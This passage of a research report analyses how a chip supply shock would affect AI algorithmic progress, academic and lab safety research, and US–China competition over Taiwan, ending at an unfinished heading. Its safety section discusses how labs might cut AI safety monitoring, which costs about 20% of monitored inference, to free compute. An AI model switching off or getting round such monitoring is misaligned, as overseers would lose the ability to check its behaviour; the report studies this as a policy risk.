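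rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labor. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The constant θ sets the overall speed. F combines compute and labor into a single measure of research effort:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

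Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity. When σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes. When it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions.

Suppose that compute and labor have equal weights and a lab loses half its research compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, it could restore its research effort by increasing its research staff by 62%. With an elasticity of 1, it would need twice as many people. With an elasticity near zero, no amount of hiring would help.

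Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from labs' past choices. If labs keep their costs down, the mix they choose should follow relative prices:

ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

For example, if wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using 2.6% more compute per worker, σ is about 2.6. The data consist of 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

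The second model replaces research compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest training runs, on the assumption that researchers need bigger experiments as models grow. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are strong complements.

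The models give different results because they use different prices for compute. The price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they were replacing labor with compute. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. If labs spent more on experiments even as these became more expensive, they probably could not do without them.

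| Data or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The raw-compute result is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the alternative results qualitatively similar. With different compute prices, the elasticity falls below 1, which would make compute and labor weak complements. The estimate for 2020 onward is above 1, but not reliably, because its standard error is 0.67.

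The data are weak in both models. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the estimates of each lab's mix of GPUs are partly guesswork.

The roughest figure is the one for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Later estimates suggest that experiments and other research used far more compute than final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results. The second model would be affected most, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier-size experiments a lab could run never changed.

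A chip freeze would not necessarily be disastrous for research, even if compute and research labor are strong complements. In the second model, research progress depends on how much research compute a lab has relative to the size of its training runs. If a lab froze both, it could run as many frontier-size experiments as before. If it instead made its next training run five times as large without increasing its research compute, it could run only a fifth as many. Training bigger models during a shortage would therefore hurt a lab's search for better algorithms more than keeping them the same size.

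Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to improve on the existing data. For instance, a lab could randomly assign teams different amounts of compute and labor and compare their progress.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues swapped out modern components of a small Transformer one at a time to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older design, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. A lab that combined several compute-saving methods during a shortage might similarly save less than it expected.

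They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend holds up to the compute used for notable models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth a 352-fold increase in compute.

A better balance between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold gain, which also depended on scale. The remaining improvements helped about equally at every scale but gave only a 2.6-fold gain. Altogether, algorithms improved about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for a developer using 2023's compute. For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, the gain might have been only 20-fold.

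The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues varied the key trend by 25% and found that the two changes still made up most of the gain, but they did not test improvements made after 2023.

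If the finding holds for newer methods, some apparent algorithmic progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing, because part of the improvement since 2017 came from running the same Transformer at sizes where its advantage was larger. Labs would keep the advantage they already have at their current scale, and a new design that worked well at that scale could still bring a large improvement. But researchers might struggle to recognize such a design if it looked unimpressive in small experiments.

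*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reading, in which labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply. In a long shortage, they might find more ways to improve small training runs, as academic labs already do. This would be another example of induced innovation, but past data can't show how well it would work, because leading labs have not had to look for such methods during a long freeze in compute.

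### Whether AI researchers would change the answer

AI does a growing share of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI could supply almost unlimited research labor, a lab might find better algorithms fast enough to make up for missing chips.

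It might even speed up without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in compute or human labor. It requires that

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, with capability measured on Epoch AI's index. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

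Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which Claude models gained about 16 points, which implies a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing, so progress may be below the threshold now and cross it later.

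Tadepalli's calculation comes closer to the threshold. With chips and human researchers held constant, AI progress accelerated in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability, because the data are too poor. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which a supply shock would make scarce.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether the compute needed for experiments limits software progress. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better predictions would reduce the need for large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments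 need.

AI systems that do research also need chips. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. During a supply halt, a lab that wanted to run more of these systems would have to take compute from experiments, training or customers, unless better algorithms reduced the compute each one needed.

Adding AI effort can also help less once the easy discoveries have been made. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept bringing improvements for longer.

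If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, AI would have to raise their rate of progress by only 83% to keep effective compute on its old trend while no new chips arrived. A one-year halt would still set labs back nearly four months compared with having the same AI researchers and a growing supply of chips, even if the shortage of compute did not slow those researchers at all.

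## What compute scarcity does to safety and academic research

A chip shortage would also affect people who study AI without trying to build a more capable model. University researchers and independent safety groups pay market prices for compute or depend on grants and donated chips, so they could run out of money in a shortage. Safety teams inside the labs share chips with the teams that train models and serve customers, and managers could decide to give those other teams priority.

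### How little compute academics start with

Most academics already work with very few chips. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 researchers in natural language processing reported how many GPUs they could use. About 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs, while the 88% of respondents with the fewest averaged about five each. Colleagues who shared a cluster may have counted the same GPUs twice, which would exaggerate the gap.

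*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reported similar limits from an April 2024 survey: the typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The organizers recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the sample may not be representative. Allen and Taufer still relied on these figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026).

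More recently, Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely grew. In fiscal 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%, and made about 20% fewer new grants even though total funding was steady. A poorly funded department would therefore enter a shortage with a flat budget and worse odds of winning a grant.

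Compute may not have been most researchers' main problem, though. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers before the 2026 shortage. More named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued, and a lack of data was a more common reason to reject a project than a lack of compute. Academic and industry researchers gave similar answers. But people tend to choose projects that suit their hardware, so someone with four GPUs may never seriously consider an idea that needs 400.

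### What a grant buys when rents rise

A grant is usually a fixed sum, so it buys less compute when rents rise. The increase in one-year H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 cut how much compute $100,000 could buy by 28%. The last two rows of the table start from the March rent and assume a price elasticity of 0.5.

| Situation | Rent per H100-hour | H100-hours for $100,000 | Time on eight H100s |
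|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | 58,800 | 306 days |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | 42,600 | 222 days |
| Data-center case, first day | $2.90 | 34,500 | 180 days |
| Taiwan case, after a year | $11.10 | 9,000 | 47 days |

Many grant holders would do worse than this. The March rent was for a year-long contract, which would cost about $165,000 for eight H100s, so a $100,000 grant couldn't pay for it. They would need a shorter rental, and those had sold out. Like the astronomers in the first mining boom, they would also be stuck with a budget written before prices rose.

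Researchers who use their university's own GPUs would be better protected. Those machines would keep running in the Taiwan case, and a department that had not planned to expand would lose little. Queues might get longer, however, as colleagues who could no longer afford to rent GPUs returned to the campus cluster. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, already described significant delays on shared university systems. Some clusters would have room for the returning users, though. The Delta cluster in Illinois, for example, was lightly used.

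### Public programs and donated compute

The main US public program addressing this problem is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to compute, data and other tools. Congress approved $30 million to continue it through fiscal 2026. CNAS compares this with the roughly $690 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest that year, or about $23,000 for every dollar of NAIRR funding.

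That ratio exaggerates the gap in research compute, because most of the companies' chips don't do research, but the gap is still enormous. At the March 2026 rental price, the whole $30 million would pay for about 1,460 H100s for a year. OpenAI alone was using more than a thousand times as much compute at the end of 2025. NAIRR's pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, so splitting those H100s equally would give each fewer than two.

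Shared national systems also tend to help the universities that already have the most. Allen and Taufer found that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the US, made up 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used about three quarters of the computing time. Emergency money might favor the same universities. In March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million program for AI in science with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer argue that such short deadlines favor institutions with established teams and administrative staff.

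A shock in 2027 would also come while the US programs are in transition. NSF's award for ACCESS, which allocates time on national computing systems, ends that year. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a NAIRR Operations Center, which is still working out how a permanent resource will operate.

The British government's AI Security Institute created The Alignment Project, an international fund for independent research on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to it in February 2026 (Business Today, 2026). The fund can support researchers who would otherwise have no funding, but like any other grant, its money would buy less compute in a shortage.

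Donated hardware is better protected from rising rents. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers outside safety researchers free time on 80 A100s, which together are about as fast at arithmetic as 25 H100s. However high rents went, these chips could still do the same work, though their owner would give up more money by not renting them out.

Free access to a company's models is less dependable. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced models in ChatGPT. Serving them takes chips that could serve paying customers, so a company short of compute might well reduce free access early. Even in normal times, researchers with such access can study a model's answers through a chat window or a programming interface, but cannot examine its internal workings or retrain it.

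### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Safety teams inside labs don't have to rent chips, but they depend on managers who could assign the same chips to other work. The best-known attempt to protect such a team's compute came in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

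*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on about half a dozen anonymous sources, reports that the team received far less than a fifth. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

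The pledge was vague enough to cause disputes even if everyone had meant to keep it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI later said it had made the commitment to AI safety work in general, not to this team.

The pledge would also have become less generous over time, because it covered only 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then quadrupled in a year, the pledged amount would be 5% of the new total. In a supply shock, a fixed amount would protect safety research better than a percentage. A lab that lost half its chips would have to give safety a larger share of the rest to keep its promise, but if it had promised 20% of its current compute, it could halve the safety team's allocation.

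It is unclear how much the 2023 chip shortage contributed to the broken promise. Five sources told Kahn that the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when one of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned days later. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start. Scarcity made every request harder to grant, but the loss of a senior ally probably mattered too.

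### What labs disclose now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company uses compute. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, and research led by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

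This 6% is far more compute than any outside safety group has. If half of Anthropic's end-2025 compute went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100e, or roughly 24 times what NAIRR's $30 million could rent. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not measure its total safety effort.

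The snapshot comes from the middle of the 2026 shortage. Without a figure from before the shortage, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it reduced the share. Labs' public cuts that year affected products and customers. They may also have cut safety work without saying so, since they would have had little reason to announce it.

One event at OpenAI suggests that a lab may put safety research first when computing capacity is limited. In August 2026, after a security incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused many research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that safety and alignment jobs had priority. But OpenAI created this bottleneck for safety reasons, and its managers might choose differently if chips were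 scarce and customers were waiting.

Regular figures on how labs use compute would make it possible to check what they do in the next shortage. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log all their computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Compute is a good thing to audit because it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, as Anthropic argues in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

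Some computing jobs are hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. For example, teaching a model not to cheat on its training tasks makes it safer, but can also make it a better programmer. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies would otherwise have an incentive to relabel capabilities work as safety. Without a rule like this, a lab could cut safety research in a shortage and still report the same percentage of compute used for safety.

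Some people want labs to commit a much larger share of their compute to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests a quarter once models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, partly by analogy with nuclear plants, which often spend 20–30% of their capital costs on safety. The strongest public model in the proposal's comparison scored 169, so the commitment would not apply yet, and labs would have no such obligation if a hardware shock came before models reached 205.

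### Whether safety loses more than capabilities

Safety research, like a final training run, uses so little compute that a lab could easily protect it. Suppose a lab spends 6% of its research compute on safety and then loses half the total. It could keep safety work at full size by cutting everything else by 53% instead of 50%. Even if it abolished safety research, everything else would still shrink by 47%. A lab that cut its safety team heavily would therefore be doing so by choice.

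Safety research may also depend less on compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, half of what the lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety:

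safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(new safety share / normal safety share)

Under Gan's assumptions, halving the safety share of compute slows safety learning by 15%. Halving the compute for capabilities research slows that research by 29%, because its pace is proportional to the square root of its total compute. A lab would have to cut the safety share by 83% to slow safety learning by 29%. Gan did not measure these relationships, so the result mainly shows that the effect of a compute cut on safety research depends on whether safety researchers can learn without large experiments.

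Many academics can still do safety research when compute is scarce. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, often uses small models, and a researcher with four GPUs can do a good deal of it. In the April 2024 survey, 57% of academics used their GPUs to analyze models. Slower progress at the frontier would also give evaluators more time with each model. If labs released new models half as often, a group with the same chips could run twice as many tests on each one.

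Research on the largest models is much more exposed to a shortage. DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit format, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in eight H100s. Even compressed to 4 bits, it would not fit on four H100s, and compression might change the behavior the researcher wanted to study. Newer open models can be larger still. In the Taiwan case, an outside group that wanted to test one would have to rent GPUs when they were scarce and expensive.

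OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do alignment work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute. If scarcity left more of this work to the labs, fewer people without a stake in a company's products could check its safety claims.

Labs may be more tempted to cut monitoring than research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the amount varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a lab with 120,000 chips would use 100,000 to run its models and 20,000 to monitor them. Switching off the monitoring would let it run 20% more work on the same chips. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the possible company-wide saving is unknown.

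The claim that safety loses more than capabilities is therefore more convincing when applied to outside researchers than to the labs' own safety teams. In the Taiwan case, an academic who rents chips to study large models could lose most of that work within a year, while the labs whose models they study would still have their chips and long leases. OpenAI's broken pledge suggests that internal safety teams could also lose out, but it is one case, and no lab has published figures from both before and during a shortage.

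## How a chip supply crisis could change competition between states

Governments could respond to a chip crisis by slowing AI development together, or by hoarding the remaining chips and even attacking a rival before it recovered. No government has faced this choice on the scale of the Taiwan case, so the evidence comes from formal models, war games and how states acted in past shortages of chips and other goods.

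### A model of safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

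Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins at e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster at e = 1.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can let it win, which is worth s × (1 − e). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. The two options are equally good when

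s − Δ = s × (1 − e), or s = Δ / e

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader took more care, the second team would overtake it. If the lead shrinks to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

Knowing a rival's position can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues model this by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. The higher µ is, the less a team gains, relatively, by skimping on safety. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1 (each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster), their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

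A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), is less favorable to secrecy. Two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with the earlier result. Ignorance removes a reason to cut corners when teams choose once and separately, but rivals who want to slow down together need to see whether the other side is doing so.

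### How a shock would change the race

In the racing model, the effect of a shock depends on how it changes the gap between the top two teams. An attack on the leader's data centers would narrow the gap and make the leader less careful. In the Taiwan case, the ratio between two labs' compute would stay the same if neither received new chips, but the follower could still narrow the gap between their models by copying the leader's methods.

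A common argument for export controls is that a supply shock hitting only the follower would widen the gap and let the leader take more care. This works only if the follower is the leader's closest competitor. The leading American labs' closest competitors are mostly each other, so cutting off China would do little to ease the race between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A shock could also force weaker teams out, which would usually make the race safer. In the version of the model where nobody knows anyone's capability, going from five teams to two raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.5 (with µ and e both equal to 1). But a shortage could also make skimping on safety more rewarding, which is like a fall in µ. A lab that can't buy chips might gain more from switching off its safety monitoring than a lab that can.

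We should not take the model's numbers literally. When the top two teams are tied, it predicts no safety precautions at all, but labs with nearly equal AI systems do spend money on safety. It also assumes a single winner and no government that could stop the race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar trade-off on people. The main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

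The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks at a maximum of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players instead reacted to each other. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe.

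Players also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so the study's title overstates its evidence. The evidence that players reacted to their opponent's behavior is stronger. If governments react similarly, a rival's visible actions after a shock could matter more than the exact number of chips each side has lost.

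### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

War is destructive, so two states should normally be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. According to bargaining theory, they may fail because nothing forces a state that is growing stronger to keep its promises of generosity once it has more power. A declining rival that expects broken promises may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

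Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 in total. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, at a cost of c. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to q. A share w of the total value comes after that change. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the meantime, it would later offer only what its rival could get by fighting. The declining state therefore attacks if

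p − c > (1 − w) + w × (q − c)

where the last bracket counts as zero if it is negative, since nobody has to start a losing war. With p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and w = 0.9, the state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 43%. If war costs more than 0.4, it never attacks, because the rising state can always offer it something better.

A shock that hit both sides equally would weaken this motive by postponing the shift in power. If w fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in the example, the declining state would attack only if it expected its chance to drop below 24%. A one-sided shock could strengthen the motive, because a state that loses its chips may expect its position to get worse every year. In bargaining theory, a widening gap therefore gives the weaker side a reason to attack, whereas in the racing model a wide gap is safer because it lets the leader be careful.

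A state with a temporary advantage could also be tempted to act before losing it. If chip production in Taiwan stopped, and China could still make chips while the United States could not, China might want to settle disputes before American supply recovered. The United States might likewise want to use its larger stock of compute before China caught up.

In these arguments, states are usually competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

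Nuclear weapons are one reason for doubt. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI probably could not give a state a reliable way to destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled into ports. If Fearon is right, China would have less to fear from an American lead, and war would leave both sides worse off by far more than the 0.1 in the example.

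Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence, however. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. He also notes that China might not want to stop American labs. It could let them make the expensive discoveries, steal or copy the results, and expect to put them to better use.

The contributors also disagree about whether a delay would make the world safer. Miles Brundage argues that the speed of the competition leads companies and countries to cut corners, which suggests that a supply shock could help. Sarah Kreps considers the long, uncertain period before AGI the main danger, because states may misjudge each other's progress and intentions. A shock would prolong that period, but a halt in chip deliveries would also remove one source of uncertainty, because neither side could secretly receive large numbers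 of new chips.

### Accidents, attacks and blame

An earthquake and a cyberattack could stop the same factories but leave governments with different beliefs about their rivals. The racing model represents this difference as a change in enmity. If the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4, even though neither side's capability has changed.

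Governments might not know at first what kind of shock they faced. CNAS (2022) ran a virtual strategy game with teams for the United States, China and Taiwan, in which a disruption caused a global shortage of the most advanced chips. According to *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022), doubt about whether a Chinese cyberattack had stopped production set off an international crisis. The researchers warned that such a crisis could halt the world economy and lead to a military confrontation.

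Mueller similarly distinguishes attacks that everyone would notice, such as a large missile strike, from cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, in which the attacker could hide its role. A victim that did not know who attacked it could not convincingly threaten retaliation and might blame an innocent state. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, so a misunderstood power failure would probably not cause one by itself. The greater danger is that leaders who already expected an attack would treat the failure as confirmation.

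### Who would gain if Taiwan's output stopped

The United States would still have far more compute than China after a year without Taiwanese chips, but its lead would be much smaller than it had planned. If the halt began at the end of 2025, the United States would have about 14.4 million H100e and China about 2 million, a ratio of 7.2 to 1, based on Epoch AI's figures of 72% and 10% for their shares of compute.

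The table shows how that ratio would change if American production stopped completely, under different assumptions about Huawei. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, but it might make about 230,000 a year if it could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

| Length of halt | Huawei makes 880,000 H100e a year | Huawei makes 230,000 a year | Huawei starts at 880,000 and doubles output yearly |
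|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.2 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 1 year | 5.0 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 2 years | 3.8 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 4 years | 2.6 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Without the halt, American compute would have grown at its usual 2.5-fold annual rate to about 36 million H100e after a year. China would have had about 3.4 million if Huawei met its target and smuggling stayed at its 2025 level, so the United States would have led by almost 11 to 1. A one-year halt would therefore cut the planned American advantage by more than half.

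China would still need about 14 years to catch up if it produced 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, or about nine if 9% of the chips on both sides failed every year. It would pull ahead only if its output grew rapidly during a halt of several years.

American production would matter just as much. To keep its 7.2-to-1 advantage while Huawei made 880,000 H100e a year, the United States would need about 6.3 million a year from outside Taiwan, or 29% of what it would otherwise have added. TSMC's Arizona plant could not supply this while its chips needed packaging in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, thought the United States was unlikely to achieve much independence from Taiwan before 2030.

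The table probably overstates China's position. A war would interrupt supplies of the foreign materials and spare parts that China's own chip plants need, and could bring new sanctions. Chinese labs would also lose access to smuggled chips and might lose the data centers they rent abroad. Converting Huawei's chips to H100 equivalents also overstates how well they train frontier models. An earthquake would do much less damage to China's position than a war would.

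If China took over Taiwan peacefully and the chip factories kept running, China could decide who received their chips. The United States would then be the side exposed to a one-sided supply cut.

### Whether chips protect Taiwan

Many people believe that a "silicon shield" protects Taiwan, because a war would cut off chips to China as well as its rivals. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war over Taiwan could cost $10 trillion, about 10% of global output in 2024. China could not avoid much of this cost by capturing the factories. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because it depends on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. According to Fortune (2023), the historian Chris Miller agreed that the plants could hardly operate without imported gases, chemicals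 and spare parts.

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that TSMC's foreign suppliers are the real deterrent to an invasion of Taiwan. High trade volumes did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Russia later found other buyers for its energy. Conquest can also be profitable when the prize is easy to extract, as when Japan seized oil fields in what is now Indonesia during the Second World War. If TSMC could make advanced chips with only Taiwanese inputs, its factories would tempt an invader, but they are a poor prize because ASML and a few other foreign firms could stop them from working.

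Pham and Scholten also discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A state that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may go to war. This is a problem for the silicon shield, because US export controls have already cut China's access to the best Taiwanese chips, leaving it with less to lose from a halt in supply.

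Powers-Riggs and Bresnick go further and argue that Taiwan's chip industry, which is supposed to deter a Chinese attack, could become a reason for one. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they could try to cut off the chips that made it possible. This would work even if China could not run the factories it captured. An attack would cut off less of America's supply as TSMC moved production abroad, which gives China a reason to act sooner. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most, and doubt that Xi Jinping is eager to take the risk.

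The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) gives a reason to doubt that chips are China's motive for taking Taiwan. Beijing wanted unification long before the AI boom, and its regulators have considered barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad. Such a ban would be strange if China were planning to seize TSMC, but it would make the country better able to withstand a halt in chip supplies from Taiwan.

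The United States has become more dependent on Taiwan. Nvidia's Rubin generation relies on 150 supply-chain partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), a commentary in The Wall Street Journal, concludes that Washington can't let its main rival control this industry. Taiwan's government is counting on this sort of interest. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes the government's hope that technology from advanced chips to drone swarms will deter Beijing.

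The "silicon shield" is a better argument against invading Taiwan to capture its chip factories than against blockading it to stop their exports. A one-year blockade would still be a poor way to win the AI race, since the United States would keep about five times as much compute as China. It would appeal more to a leader who expected exports to stop for several years, or who wanted Taiwan for other reasons and saw damage to American AI as an extra benefit.

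### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

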